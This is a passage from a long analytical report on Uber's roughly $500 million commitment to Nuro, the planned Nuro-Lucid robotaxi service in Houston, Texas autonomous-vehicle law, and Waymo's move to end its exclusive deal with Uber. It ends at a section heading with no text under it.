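These figures assume that Uber makes every milestone payment, that all the money goes into equity, and that nobody else buys new shares, since that would shrink Uber's percentage. Uber's true stake is undisclosed, and 8% is only a reasonable middle guess.

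### What Uber gets for the money

The most immediate purpose of the money is to keep Nuro going until it has customers. Roy called it "crucial runway", and Fortune (2025) described Uber's investments in Lucid and Nuro as "much-needed funds" when the companies announced their programme. Nuro's cash forecasts in 2022 implied spending of roughly $40 million a month, and $500 million would last about a year at that rate. It should last longer now because Nuro has since halved its staff.

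Uber also gets a supplier that doesn't compete with it for riders. Nuro has no ride-hailing app, so it poses less of the threat Uber described to its shareholders in 2019. The Next Web describes Uber's approach as paying for the technology and the vehicles while keeping the riders. Neither company has given this as the reason for the investment, but it fits the rest of the deal, since passengers can book the Lucid cars only through Uber.

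Although Uber has priority, Nuro can apparently still license its system to Uber's competitors. If it did, Uber would at least profit a little as a shareholder.

The shares could also be worth something as an investment. Uber's reported sale of Aurora shares is an encouraging precedent, but Lucid's share price has fallen.

Krishnamurthy also claimed a benefit for Uber's partners, saying they had raised $2.50 from other investors for every dollar Uber had invested in them. That is an average across the partners, and it does not show that the other investors invested because Uber did. At the same ratio, Nuro would raise $1.25 billion from other investors alongside Uber's $500 million, about six times the size of Nuro's 2025 funding round.

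### Is Uber just paying its own supplier?

Uber is giving Nuro money to finish a product that Uber intends to use. Critics have raised concerns about similar arrangements in Uber's other deals. Fortune (2026) wrote that Rivian might in effect be using "Uber's order book and cash" to help pay for its own self-driving development. The same could apply to Nuro, since Uber is a major investor and also brings riders to Nuro's first robotaxi.

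The investment is weak evidence that Nuro's technology works, because Uber, unlike an investor with no other interest in Nuro, might accept a poor return on the shares to get a working robotaxi. It may have done the same with Lucid. Uber might also be slow to switch to a better system after putting so much money into Nuro's. If the Nuro Driver failed, Uber's shares in Nuro would lose value and its Lucid cars would lose their planned driving system.

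Customers often help finance a supplier when the product they need doesn't exist yet. Uber first tried to develop self-driving cars itself, through its ATG unit, which was much more expensive. In 2018 alone, it spent nearly as much on research into self-driving cars and other technology as it has promised Nuro over at least two years. Uber had to pay ATG's engineers whether or not they met a target, but it can withhold part of Nuro's money.

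Investors with no ride-hailing business, such as T. Rowe Price and Fidelity, bought Nuro shares at the $6 billion valuation in April 2025, three months before the Uber deal. By then Nuro had a working system and had run delivery vehicles with nobody on board. Rivian, by contrast, told investors in 2026 that it still "intends to develop" its Level 4 system, as Fortune noted.

The defence is persuasive on cost. Nuro accounts for only about a twentieth of the roughly $10 billion Uber plans to invest in self-driving over several years, and Uber could absorb the loss of the full $500 million. The defence is less persuasive on the doubt about Nuro's technology, because the independent investors set their price before Nuro had put its system on public roads in the Gravity. Their judgement is no substitute for the driverless tests that Uber set as a condition for its own later payments.

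## The Houston plan, June 2026

On 17 June 2026, two weeks after Roy's report on Uber's commitment to Nuro, Uber, Nuro and Lucid announced that they expected to open a robotaxi service in Houston in mid-2027. Passengers will be able to book the cars only through Uber. At the time, the companies still planned to open in the Bay Area by the end of 2026, about six months before Houston. They also promised "dozens" of further markets but named none.

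Nuro was already testing the Gravity in Houston with safety operators. Its fleet in California and Texas had nearly 100 cars, about the same as in early May, and the tests ran 24 hours a day, seven days a week. The companies expected the fleet to grow within weeks, once Lucid started building "production validation" robotaxis in Arizona. Carmakers build such cars to check the final design and assembly process before normal production begins. Lucid also needed them for homologation, which means proving that a model meets the legal standards for road vehicles.

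Testing at all hours exposes the software to rush-hour traffic, darkness and nearly empty streets. It also takes a lot of people, since keeping one car on the road all week would require 21 eight-hour shifts, or just over four full-time operators. Night operators would face much the same problem as the operator in Tempe, who had to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving. The companies did not say how many cars were on the road at once.

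The release leaves out the fares and the service area, and it doesn't make clear whether anyone with the app will be able to book a car on the first day. An Uber spokesperson declined to give the number of cars, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber to Offer Robotaxis in Houston With Lucid and Nuro* (2026), and Uber did not name its local fleet partner. In Dallas, Waymo took riders from a waiting list for about six months before opening to everyone, according to the 4 August entry in Waymo's *From the road* (2026). The Houston launch could be just as gradual.

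### The depot and the charging site

Uber has leased a 50,000-square-foot depot in Houston for several years, along with a dedicated charging site that it calls a pitstop. It plans 40 fast chargers and 15 maintenance bays but has not said how many chargers will go at each site.

Uber expects construction of the depot to begin in early 2027 and has given no opening date. The companies said in their release that Uber had "secured" the depot, which makes it sound nearly ready. A summary in Transport Topics' *Uber Offers Robotaxis in Houston to Take On Waymo* describes a depot "starting early 2027", which readers could mistake for the opening date.

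That schedule leaves at most about six months for construction before the service is due to start. The chargers may take the longest. If all 40 ran at 150 kilowatts, a common rating for fast chargers, they would draw 6 megawatts, so Uber would need a large grid connection. A late depot would not necessarily stop the launch, because Uber could run a few cars from a temporary site, but it would limit the fleet's size.

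In Uber's ordinary business, drivers refuel or charge their cars, clean the seats, notice strange noises and return lost phones. Robotaxis have no driver, so Uber needs staff to do these jobs between trips. They also have jobs specific to self-driving cars, such as cleaning the sensors and checking that a knock has not moved one out of line. A smeared camera matters more on a robotaxi than on a car with a human driver, because the Nuro Driver uses its cameras to read traffic lights.

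A second charging site could save a lot of driving without passengers. A car working ten miles from the depot would drive a 20-mile round trip empty for each charge. A site closer to busy areas would shorten that trip, and cars could go to the depot only for cleaning and repairs.

The planned equipment also gives a rough idea of how many cars Uber has in mind. If each charge takes an hour, including moving the cars, and the chargers are busy half the time, 40 chargers would provide 480 charges a day, enough for 240 cars charging twice. Each of those cars could spend one full day in one of the 15 bays about every 16 days. The floor space suggests a similar fleet size. A parked car with room to manoeuvre takes up about 300 square feet, so the depot could hold around 165 cars if it contained nothing else. These assumptions could easily be wrong by half, but the site looks suited to a few hundred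 cars at most.

### The reasons for choosing Houston

The companies said they chose Houston for its size, the variety of its trips and its "clear regulatory framework". They also pointed to Nuro's presence there since 2019.

Uber will probably begin with a small part of the Houston metropolitan area. Houston is the fourth-largest city in the United States, so the market is big enough, but a few hundred cars spread across the whole area would leave riders waiting a long time.

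Operating in different kinds of cities is more useful to Nuro than to Uber, because showing that its driving system can adapt helps Nuro sell licences. Chapin, Nuro's chief operating officer, called Houston an "ideal market" for demonstrating this. A second city with different weather, roads and laws is a much better test than another Californian suburb, but those differences also give Nuro more to check before it can remove the safety operators.

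Nuro's experience delivering groceries and pizzas in Houston should help it know the streets and deal with city officials and emergency services. That experience is weaker evidence that the robotaxi will work, because the delivery vehicles were slower and carried no passengers.

Texas's rules are clear mainly because they require very little. They had been in force for less than three weeks when the companies praised them.

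### Freeways, floods and airports

The companies' release calls the Houston metropolitan area large and complex but does not otherwise discuss its driving conditions. Long distances may cause the most trouble for passengers. Nuro has restricted the Gravity to roads with speed limits of 45 mph or less when no operator is on board. A 20-mile trip takes 20 minutes on a freeway at 60 mph, but 48 minutes on streets at an average of 25 mph. Few people would choose the slower ride unless it was much cheaper. If Nuro keeps this restriction until the launch, the service will mainly suit short trips.

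Waymo's experience suggests that expanding to freeways takes time even for the market leader. It stopped freeway trips for two months in 2026 because of problems with construction zones, and recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles, according to KPRC AM 950's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026). It resumed them in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles at the end of July. In Dallas, it was only about to begin driverless freeway tests in August, six months after opening service there.

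Houston's freeways also have high-occupancy vehicle (HOV) lanes, reserved for cars carrying more than one person. Some of these lanes run towards the centre in the morning and away from it in the afternoon, so the correct direction depends on the time of day. In March 2026, somebody filmed a Waymo car trying to enter an HOV lane in downtown Houston the wrong way, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is unclear whether the changing direction caused the mistake.

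Flooding is a more serious danger. In April a Waymo car drove into floodwater in San Antonio, ABC13 Houston reported, and the company later recalled about 3,500 vehicles. The news aggregator Particle News reported that Waymo had also paused its service in some Texas cities because of how its cars handled flooded roads. Sensors can detect the water's surface but not the road beneath it, so the software may struggle to judge the water's depth.

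Heavy rain could create another problem in Houston. According to Nuro's guide for Texas emergency crews, the Gravity stops when it rains heavily. That is sensible on a road that drains well, but it could leave passengers sitting in rising water on a street that is starting to flood. Nuro's remote staff might be able to move the car if the mobile network still works. Bringing the cars in before a storm would be safer, but riders would then lose the service when many of them wanted a ride.

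Houston's summer heat is less dangerous but adds to the cost. An electric robotaxi has to cool its cabin and computer even while it waits for a passenger, which drains the battery, so it has to recharge sooner.

Airport trips are valuable to a ride-hailing company, but they may come late in the rollout. George Bush Intercontinental, Houston's largest airport, is about 20 miles north of the city centre, and the quick route is by freeway. A robotaxi also has to find its passenger at a crowded kerb and leave without blocking other cars. In August, Waymo was still testing at the Love Field terminals in Dallas. On 14 October, it opened San Antonio's airport to riders and removed the waiting list there. The Houston release contains no promise about airports.

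### What Texas law requires

Texas opened its roads to driverless cars in 2017 through Senate Bill 2205. A car could drive itself with nobody inside if it could obey the traffic laws, carried a recording device, met federal standards, and had ordinary registration and insurance. Companies didn't need a permit, and neither state agencies nor cities could add regulations.

In 2025 the state legislature added a requirement for companies through Senate Bill 2807. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) still describes the bill as meant to encourage lorry firms to fit safety equipment without turning their contractors into employees, so legislators evidently attached the rules on self-driving cars to a bill about something else.

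Texas now requires companies to get state authorisation before carrying passengers or goods commercially without a human driver. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles began taking applications on 21 April 2026, according to its *Texas Rolls Out Authorization System for Commercial Automated Motor Vehicles* (2026), and began enforcing the requirement on 28 May. Operating without authorisation is a criminal offence, and each day of unauthorised operation counts as a separate offence.

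TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* lists what a company must acknowledge in writing about its vehicles:

- They can obey Texas traffic and vehicle laws.
- They carry a recording device.
- Their driving system complies with federal law.
- They can reach a "minimal risk condition", such as a safe stop, if the driving system fails.
- They have Texas registration and title.
- They have the required insurance.

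The company must also certify that it has given the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan explaining how emergency crews should deal with its vehicles. If the paperwork is complete, TxDMV has to approve the application. The authorisation is free and does not expire.

TxDMV does not test the cars or ask for a minimum number of test miles. Tesla declared that its Texas robotaxis were Level 4 after classifying them as Level 2, according to The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026). Tesla may have improved its system in the meantime, but the law did not require the state to check. A Texas authorisation is therefore poor evidence that a robotaxi is safe.

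The state has more power after something goes wrong, but the process can be slow. If TxDMV finds that a vehicle is unsafe and has caused, or is likely to cause, serious injury, it must notify the company and allow a reasonable time to correct the fault. It can restrict or withdraw the authorisation only after that. The company can ask for a review and then a hearing. If the hearing is not held within about two months, the company automatically gets its authorisation back.

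TxDMV can, however, suspend a company immediately for failing to update its documents, including its contact details, but it cannot act as quickly against a company whose cars run red lights.

Police can still enforce traffic laws in the meantime. They issue the ticket to the holder of the authorisation, or to the car's owner if nobody holds one. If Nuro holds the authorisation for the Houston service, it will receive the tickets even for cars that Uber owns.

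The 2025 law also brings robotaxis under the state's existing rules for ride-hailing companies. Uber may use cars that it owns or that another company runs under contract, and the cars need the same insurance as those of human drivers. The law makes some exceptions. For example, a robotaxi does not need four doors, and the state's pilot programme on access for disabled passengers does not apply to ride-hailing companies that use robotaxis.

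Houston's city government has little control over robotaxis. City of Austin's *Autonomous Vehicles* states, "Cities in Texas cannot regulate autonomous vehicles." The 2025 law lifted the 2017 ban on regulation by state agencies but kept the ban on regulation by cities. Houston cannot cap the number of robotaxis or keep them away from schools, although its police can stop a car that breaks the law.

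California requires far more before a launch, including set test mileages, a safety case and official approval of where the cars may drive. In Texas, the company decides when and where its cars are ready. Developers can therefore start sooner, whether they are good or careless, and the public learns much less about them before the cars arrive.

### Nuro's authorisation

Nuro had almost certainly obtained its Texas authorisation before the Houston announcement. Quartz (2026) reported in late May that Nuro had registered 47 vehicles in the state's new database, and TxDMV lets companies manage a list of vehicles only after approving their application. Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also lists Nuro's emergency plan.

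Nuro did not need the authorisation for tests with safety operators, because the requirement covers only commercial trips without a human driver. Quartz describes the law as applying to companies that "test or deploy" self-driving vehicles, which is too broad. Nuro was presumably preparing for commercial driverless trips. The 47 vehicles could all be Gravitys, or they could include Priuses or delivery robots.

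The Houston service's wait until mid-2027 is more likely due to the unfinished depot, the supply of production cars and the driving system than to state permission. Nuro had yet to test the driving system in a Gravity without an operator. The companies could in principle have opened in Houston before the Bay Area, where they still lacked several permits. The Bay Area launch was later delayed to early 2027, which leaves them less time to learn from their first city before they open the second.

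### Waymo and the other competitors

Waymo was already carrying passengers in Houston when Uber announced its plan, though at first they needed an invitation or early access. On 21 August 2026, Waymo opened the service to anyone with its app (Taylor, 2026, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to anyone with the app in Houston*). In December it began letting teenagers as young as 13 ride without an adult (Barbee, 2026, *Waymo launches driverless rides for teens in Houston*). If Uber keeps to its schedule, Waymo will have been open to all adults in Houston for about ten months by the time riders can book the first Gravity.

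The new law has made it easier to compare the companies, because TxDMV publishes the number of vehicles each has registered in Texas. Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026) gave the first official counts for Waymo and Tesla, and Quartz added the others:

| Company | Vehicles registered in Texas, late May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Waymo | 577 |
| Avride | 317 |
| Nuro | 47 |
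| Tesla | 42 |
| Zoox | 35 |

These totals cover all of Texas, where Waymo also runs in Austin, Dallas and San Antonio. An equal split among the four cities would give Houston about 144 cars. By that rough estimate, a depot for a couple of hundred Gravitys could give Uber a Houston fleet similar in size to Waymo's in the spring, though Waymo may have added cars since.

The counts also go out of date quickly. By late November, Tesla had registered 1,107 of its two-seat Cybercabs in Texas, including 285 added in a single day, according to *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026). Riders had spotted only 518 Cybercabs, so many may not have been in service. Likewise, the registration of Nuro's 47 vehicles doesn't show that they are carrying passengers.

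Amazon's Zoox started later, in September, when it began testing in Houston with Toyota Highlanders fitted with sensors, according to Herger's *Zoox Starts Tests in Houston and San Diego* (2026). A company can test in a city for a long time before it takes passengers there, but some local coverage made the tests sound like a launch. CultureMap Houston's *Amazon’s Zoox robotaxi service gears up to hit Houston roads* (2026) described Zoox as the latest operator competing for local riders, and KTRH's *Zoox Autonomous Vehicles are Headed to the Space City* (2026) called Houston one of Zoox's newest markets.

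Uber's main advantage is that people in Houston already use its app. It can also send a human driver when a robotaxi is unsuitable, such as for a freeway trip to the airport or when a storm has taken the robotaxis off the road. Waymo's own app cannot do that. This makes it easier for Uber to start with a small service, because customers outside the robotaxi area can still get a ride. The companies did not say in their release how the plan would affect Uber's human drivers in Houston.

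### Emergency crews, officials and the public

Emergency crews complain that robotaxis get in their way. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new Texas rules to incidents in which robotaxis had blocked first responders. In Austin, a video showed a stopped Waymo car blocking first responders, and local authorities raised their concerns with the company, according to ABC13 Houston's headlines. The emergency plans should help firefighters learn how to move a stopped car, but they don't prevent cars from stopping in the wrong place.

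Politicians have generally been favourable. At a hearing in February 2026, Ted Cruz, a Republican senator for Texas, said the evidence increasingly showed that advanced self-driving cars reduced crashes, and he urged Congress to set more safeguards. Texans polled in June also supported the idea of self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies, according to Ardary (2026), in *Poll*.

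The city of Houston told ABC13 Houston that it had no public dashboard of incidents involving robotaxis. Austin has one, and in early June it showed a single collision for 2026. That count may be incomplete. Federal records listed 17 incidents involving Tesla's Austin fleet between July 2025 and April 2026, according to Particle News, although most could have happened in 2025.

Houston residents can report dangerous driving through an online complaints process that TxDMV opened when enforcement began (TxDMV, *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements*, 2026). But the department has said it is unlikely to act against a company unless the driving could cause serious injury or death, so local police will usually handle a robotaxi that only blocks a street.

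## Uber's other partners and the end of Waymo's exclusive deal

After handing its own self-driving programme to Aurora, Uber set out to offer other companies' self-driving cars on its app alongside human drivers. In November 2025 Khosrowshahi named this mixed platform as one of six growth areas for Uber, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Misses Estimates Even as Rideshare, Delivery Trips Soar*. By April 2026 Uber had agreements with more than 25 companies, S&P Global (2026) reported, though that count includes makers of delivery robots and self-driving lorries.

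Human drivers make it easier for Uber to keep its robotaxis busy. Suppose a district needs 300 cars on a Friday night and 100 on a weekday afternoon. A company with only robotaxis must either own 300 and leave most of them idle for much of the week, or own fewer and keep people waiting on Friday nights. Uber could run 100 robotaxis all week and use human drivers to meet the extra demand.

The plan only works if developers are willing to share their riders with Uber, and Waymo, the largest developer in America, has become less willing to do so.

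### Khosrowshahi's comparison with AI models

On Uber's earnings call of 5 August 2026, Khosrowshahi said he expected self-driving cars, which he called "physical AI", to develop the way AI models had. He argued that several leading AI models had emerged, along with a growing group of open ones, although many people had expected a few years earlier that AI would converge on a single model. As evidence that self-driving cars would follow, he said that within a week Nvidia had released an open driving model called Alpamayo, the British developer Wayve had received a permit in the UK, and Zoox had won approval to expand its robotaxi service.

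Khosrowshahi thinks much of the value in robotaxis will lie in bringing the cars to market, because companies have to launch them one city at a time, under local rules, and cope with demand that rises and falls. He wants Uber to lead that business. Uber will have more bargaining power if many driving systems work about equally well, since their developers will compete for its riders, but less if one developer's system stays far ahead.

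The comparison supports the first half of his argument better than the second. Several companies are making progress, but the makers of the best-known AI models also sell directly to the public through their own apps, much as Waymo does. Changing suppliers is also harder with cars, because Lucid has to build Nuro's sensors into every Gravity and Nuro has to test the combination, whereas a software company can often switch AI models by changing some code. A second-rate driving system may never be safe enough to run without an operator, while a chatbot of that quality may still find customers if it is cheap.

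### The main partners

Most of the future dates in this table are planned dates that Khosrowshahi gave in August. He did not say who would own most of the cars or whether they would start with safety operators. A dash marks a detail he left out.

| Partner | Cities and dates on Uber's app | Driverless on Uber's app? | Owner of the cars | Uber's investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro and Lucid | Bay Area, early 2027; Houston, mid-2027 | Not yet; tests began by November 2026 | Uber or its fleet partners | Nearly $500 million committed to Nuro; $500 million in Lucid |
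| Waymo | Austin, since March 2025; Atlanta, since June 2025 | Yes | Waymo | None known |
| Rivian | San Francisco and Miami, perhaps 2028 | Not yet | Uber or its fleet partners | $300 million at first, up to $1.25 billion |
| Pony.ai | Zagreb, late 2026, with a company called Verne | – | – | Reported plan to buy shares |
| Avride | Dallas, since 2025 | – | – | – |
| Zoox | Las Vegas, late 2026 | – | – | – |
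| Wayve | London and Tokyo, late 2026 | – | – | – |
| Baidu | London, late 2026 | – | – | – |
| Nvidia | Los Angeles and San Francisco, 2027; 28 cities by 2028 | – | – | – |

Uber's partners do different jobs. Waymo brings a finished service with its own cars. Nvidia supplies computers and driving software, so another company has to provide the vehicle. Rivian plans to make both the car and the driving system.

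Khosrowshahi said Uber was "live in seven cities" and on track for 15 by the end of 2026. He counted a city as live whether or not its cars had operators in them. The seven were probably Austin, Atlanta, Dallas, Las Vegas, Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Riyadh, which are the cities on S&P Global's April list other than Phoenix. Hyundai's self-driving company, Motional, runs the Las Vegas cars, and China's WeRide runs those in the three Middle Eastern cities.

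The figure of 15 looks ambitious. The launches he named for the rest of 2026 would have brought the total to only 11, by adding the Bay Area, London, Tokyo and Zagreb. He also named Las Vegas, but it already had a service. The public launch in the Bay Area has since slipped to 2027. Uber must have been counting on launches he did not name.

Uber also plans to have some partners compete with each other. Wayve and Baidu are both due in London, and Zoox would join Motional in Las Vegas. San Francisco could have cars from Nuro, Nvidia and Rivian by 2028. This competition should help Uber negotiate, and it means Nuro can't count on being Uber's only supplier even in its first city.

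### How Waymo came to Uber's app

Waymo and Uber settled their lawsuit in 2018 and were working together within about five years. Their first joint service was a pilot in Phoenix, where Waymo also took bookings through its own app.

In September 2024 Uber and Waymo announced a closer arrangement for Austin and Atlanta, where riders would be able to book Waymo's electric Jaguars only through Uber. Uber would dispatch, clean and repair the cars. Waymo would test and operate the driving system, and provide roadside assistance and other help for riders, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Uber, Waymo Expand Driverless Rides to Austin, Atlanta* (2024).

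The Austin service opened on 4 March 2025 (Axios, *Uber riders might find no one in the driver's seat*, 2025), and Atlanta followed on 24 June (Fortune, 2025). Both services started small. At the Atlanta launch, Uber described a service area of 65 square miles and put the Austin fleet at about 100 cars. The companies expected the fleets to grow into the hundreds.

Riders in Austin and Atlanta may be offered a Waymo when they request an UberX, an Uber Comfort or one of the electric options, and they can accept or decline it, according to Uber's *Riders in Austin and Atlanta can now access Waymo autonomous rides* (2026). They cannot order a Waymo directly, but a setting in the app improves their chances of being offered one. Uber does not offer Waymos to riders who request a larger UberXL, a shared ride or Uber Premier.

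The exclusivity apparently bound Uber as well. An Uber spokesperson later said that ending it would "allow us to launch with other AV providers in those cities" (quoted in Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*). The restriction may be one reason Uber introduced Avride in Dallas and chose Houston rather than Austin for Nuro and Lucid.

### Disputes over routes, cleaning and laws

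Waymo and Uber did not extend their partnership beyond Atlanta. By July 2026 Waymo had opened in six more cities outside San Francisco and Los Angeles without Uber, and it had left Uber's app in Phoenix. Popa reported the Phoenix split in late June in *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix after three years* (2026), but the arrangement had ended in May, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Waymo计划独立进入两地Robotaxi市场，放弃与Uber合作* (2026).

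The *Financial Times*' sources said Waymo and Uber had quarreled over the quality of the service. Waymo objected to Uber's route planning and to how clean Uber kept the cars. Uber complained about limits on how it could deploy them. The sources blamed Uber's routing for a group of Waymo cars getting lost in Atlanta in May. Uber had also written to Waymo about Waymo cars illegally passing school buses.

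These complaints closely match how the companies divided the work. Waymo relied on Uber to send the cars to the right places and keep them clean. Waymo's software had to obey the law while driving Uber's customers. When something went wrong, each company could plausibly blame the other's part of the work.

Uber and Waymo also wanted different laws. *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app* (Popa, 2026) reports that Uber lobbied in Washington, DC, and New Jersey for a "hybrid network" rule, which would make driverless cars share a platform with human drivers. IT之家 relays that Uber's proposal in New Jersey was for human drivers to provide at least 85% of a robotaxi platform's trips during a three-year pilot. Waymo favoured high licence fees for new operators of self-driving cars, which would presumably hurt smaller developers most, including some of Uber's partners.

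Uber would easily meet the 85% rule, but an app that offers only robotaxis could not. To comply, a platform with 500,000 robotaxi trips a week would need about 2.8 million weekly trips with human drivers. Waymo would have to recruit those drivers itself or put its cars on an app that already had them, such as Uber's.

Khosrowshahi defended a slower approach to regulation on the August call. He said lawmakers had real concerns about jobs, congestion and safety, and gave the example of self-driving cars blocking a presidential motorcade in Washington. Those concerns are reasonable, but delay would also suit Uber. Earlier on the call, he said that self-driving cars would spread more slowly than AI had, partly because of regulation, and that Uber had time to develop other partners and get attractive terms.

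### Waymo's notice to Uber

On 24 July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Waymo was exploring ways to leave the partnership. Uber confirmed a narrower step. Waymo had given notice that it would open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, which will end the exclusivity in both cities. *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026) reported that Uber's shares fell more than 4% on 24 July.

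Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, explained the decision in a November interview with Bloomberg, quoted in Slashdot's *Waymo Cuts Ties With Uber, Will Serve Riders Directly* (2026). She said Waymo had used partners early on because it lacked scale, which made the service "a little bit of a crapshoot" for riders, who could not know whether a Waymo would come. She added that people who used Waymo's own app in San Francisco and elsewhere wanted the same service when they travelled. She also called learning from and working with Uber "a really important part of our journey".

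Uber replied that Waymo had chosen to leave out a filter that would let riders request only self-driving cars, according to Ubergizmo's *Waymo To End Uber Partnership And Launch Standalone App In 2028* (2026). If so, Waymo is partly responsible for the uncertainty Mawakana criticised. Waymo may have left the filter out because, with about 100 cars in a city, many riders who used it could have waited a long time or found no car at all.

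But she also said Waymo wanted its own relationship with riders, which a filter would not have provided. Even with a perfectly reliable Waymo button in its app, Uber would still have controlled the layout and could have steered customers towards another company's cars.

### Whether Waymo cars can stay

Waymo cars can stay on Uber's app after January 2028. The companies' current contract keeps the existing fleet there until at least May 2028, so people in Austin and Atlanta should be able to book a Waymo through either company's app for about four months.

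After that, the cars can stay on Uber only if both companies agree. Uber wants to keep them and will list Waymo rides while an agreement remains in effect, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026). Waymo has made no public promise beyond May. Headlines about Waymo cutting ties with Uber are therefore premature, though they may turn out to be right.

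In August, Khosrowshahi told analysts he believed that Uber would still be operating with Waymo in both cities "next year", meaning 2027. This was less reassuring than it seemed, because the contract already covered all of 2027.

Phoenix is the closest precedent, and it is discouraging for Uber. Riders there could book Waymo's cars through either company's app, and the cars left Uber's app after three years. Austin and Atlanta might go differently, because Uber has been doing much more of the work there and Waymo would have to find another way to get it done. But Waymo already uses fleet-management companies and Uber's competitor Lyft elsewhere, so it has alternatives for the depot work.

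### Does Waymo still need Uber?

Bloomberg's article in Transport Topics called the rift a "major setback" for Uber. Waymo had roughly 4,000 cars in November and was making more than 500,000 trips a week in 14 cities, but it offered rides through Uber in only two of those cities. Uber expected about 700 driverless cars from all its partners by the end of the year, according to ABC Bourse's *Uber dépasse les attentes de Wall Street* (2026). By Mawakana's account, Waymo turned to Uber because it lacked scale, and on these figures it no longer does.

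Investors worry that other developers will follow Waymo and offer rides without Uber once their cars work well. Uber would then have helped them through the difficult early period, only to lose the most valuable service. Its stock has often fallen when Waymo announced a new city without it, and by the July report it was down almost 20% for the year.

In Uber's more hopeful account, the end of exclusivity lets it bring Waymo's competitors into Austin and Atlanta, and it still has far more riders than any robotaxi company. Uber handled about 300 million trips a week in August. Waymo's entire business equals less than 0.2% of that, so losing Waymo's trips in the two cities would barely affect Uber's current results.

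Khosrowshahi also claimed that Uber kept its partners' cars unusually busy, with each often making somewhere from the mid-20s to the low 30s of trips a day. Waymo's totals imply about 18 trips per car per day across its whole fleet. The comparison favours Uber but is rough, because Waymo's 4,000 cars presumably include some in testing or repair, average trip lengths differ between cities, and Khosrowshahi said only "often", so some cars probably made fewer trips. Some of Uber's busiest robotaxis may also be Waymos.

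San Francisco and Los Angeles are a better test, because Waymo has competed with Uber there through its own app. Krishnamurthy, Uber's finance chief, said Uber's trips in both cities had recently grown much faster than in the rest of the country. He attributed this partly to insurance savings, which Uber was reinvesting heavily in California. So Waymo has not stopped Uber from growing there, although Uber may be paying for some of that growth, and Waymo's fleet is still small.

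The pessimistic account fits the partnership's history better. Waymo asked for the change, and it already has the cars and the app to act on it. Uber's new freedom will matter only if another developer can run a good driverless service in Austin or Atlanta. Uber has until January 2028 to find one before Waymo's app opens there. Nuro is an obvious candidate for Austin, since a Texas authorisation is valid across the state, but Uber has not announced plans to use Nuro there.

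Uber's strategy doesn't require it to beat Waymo. If two or three other systems become good enough, people who already use Uber may take whichever car comes first, though Mawakana is betting that they will care which system is driving.

### What sets Nuro apart

Nuro has no consumer app, so it would have to build one and persuade people to use it before it could offer rides directly in Houston, as Waymo is doing in Austin. Nvidia, another Uber partner, also leaves it to other companies to serve riders. Uber's ties to Nuro are unusual because Uber has also invested in the carmaker, Lucid, and has a seat on Nuro's board.

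Uber's partnership with Rivian is the closest comparison to its deal with Nuro and Lucid, but Rivian plans to supply both the vehicle and the driving system, so trouble at Rivian could stop the whole project. Uber could in principle replace either Nuro or Lucid and keep the other, though that would take time and new testing.

Ownership of the cars affects the companies' bargaining power most. Waymo owns its Jaguars and can offer them through its own app as soon as the contract allows. If Nuro fell out with Uber, the Gravitys would stay with Uber or its fleet partners, but they would be of little use as robotaxis because they cannot drive themselves without Nuro's software. Uber's license terms for that software are not public, so it is unclear how long Nuro would have to keep supplying it.

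The arrangement could also repeat some of the problems in Atlanta. Uber will again send out and clean the cars while another company handles the driving. Uber has more reason to do its part well this time, because it will own some of the cars and has invested in both suppliers. Both sides will also find it harder to walk away from a dispute.

Nuro needs Uber more than Waymo did, because Waymo already had a commercial service when it joined Uber's app. Nuro's first passenger service depends on Uber for riders, cars and part of its funding. That makes Nuro a more dependable partner for Uber, but not yet a substitute for Waymo. In November 2026, when Waymo was providing more than 500,000 trips a week, Nuro was only starting to test the Gravity without an operator.

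## What owning robotaxis costs Uber

In Uber's ordinary business, drivers pay for their cars and bear the loss in value as the cars age, and a driver with no passengers costs Uber almost nothing. A robotaxi costs its owner money every day, even when it has no passengers, and in the programme with Lucid and Nuro the owner is Uber or a fleet partner.

In return, the owner keeps the part of the fare that would have gone to a driver. Uber's record 10.2 million drivers and couriers earned more than $25 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Uber's *Q2 2026 Prepared Remarks* (2026).

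### The $10 billion plan

Uber expects to commit more than $10 billion "over the coming years" to bring self-driving cars to market. In its August remarks, it divided the money into equity investments, infrastructure and vehicle offtake, or promises to buy the cars a carmaker builds. It gave no end date and no amount for any of the three.

On Uber's call the same day, Krishnamurthy, the finance chief, described two kinds of spending. One is buying shares in developers of driving software. The other is helping to pay for fleet operations and property, and making commitments to carmakers. He said Uber had already announced most of these investments.

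The deals with published figures account for less than half of the total. Uber's commitments to Nuro and Lucid come to about $1 billion, and its investment in Rivian could reach $1.25 billion. The 35,000 Lucid cars might cost $2 billion, assuming $75,000 for each Gravity and $50,000 for each Midsize. Another 10,000 cars from Rivian at $50,000 each would add $500 million. Together these come to about $4.75 billion, excluding self-driving equipment. The rest presumably covers depots, chargers, stakes in other partners and cars from other manufacturers. Uber may also be counting cars that its fleet partners will buy.

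Uber can afford the plan. Its free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was $10.1 billion in the year to June 2026. Spending $10 billion over five years would take $2 billion a year, about a fifth of that. But Uber also spent about $4 billion in the second quarter on a stake in Delivery Hero, a German food-delivery company, and intends to buy the rest with cash and debt in 2027.

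Investors disliked the announcement, according to OTP Bank's note *Uber*, which raised the possibility of Uber buying a fleet outright. Uber had already promised something close to that in its contract with Lucid.

### 120,000 promised, 700 expected

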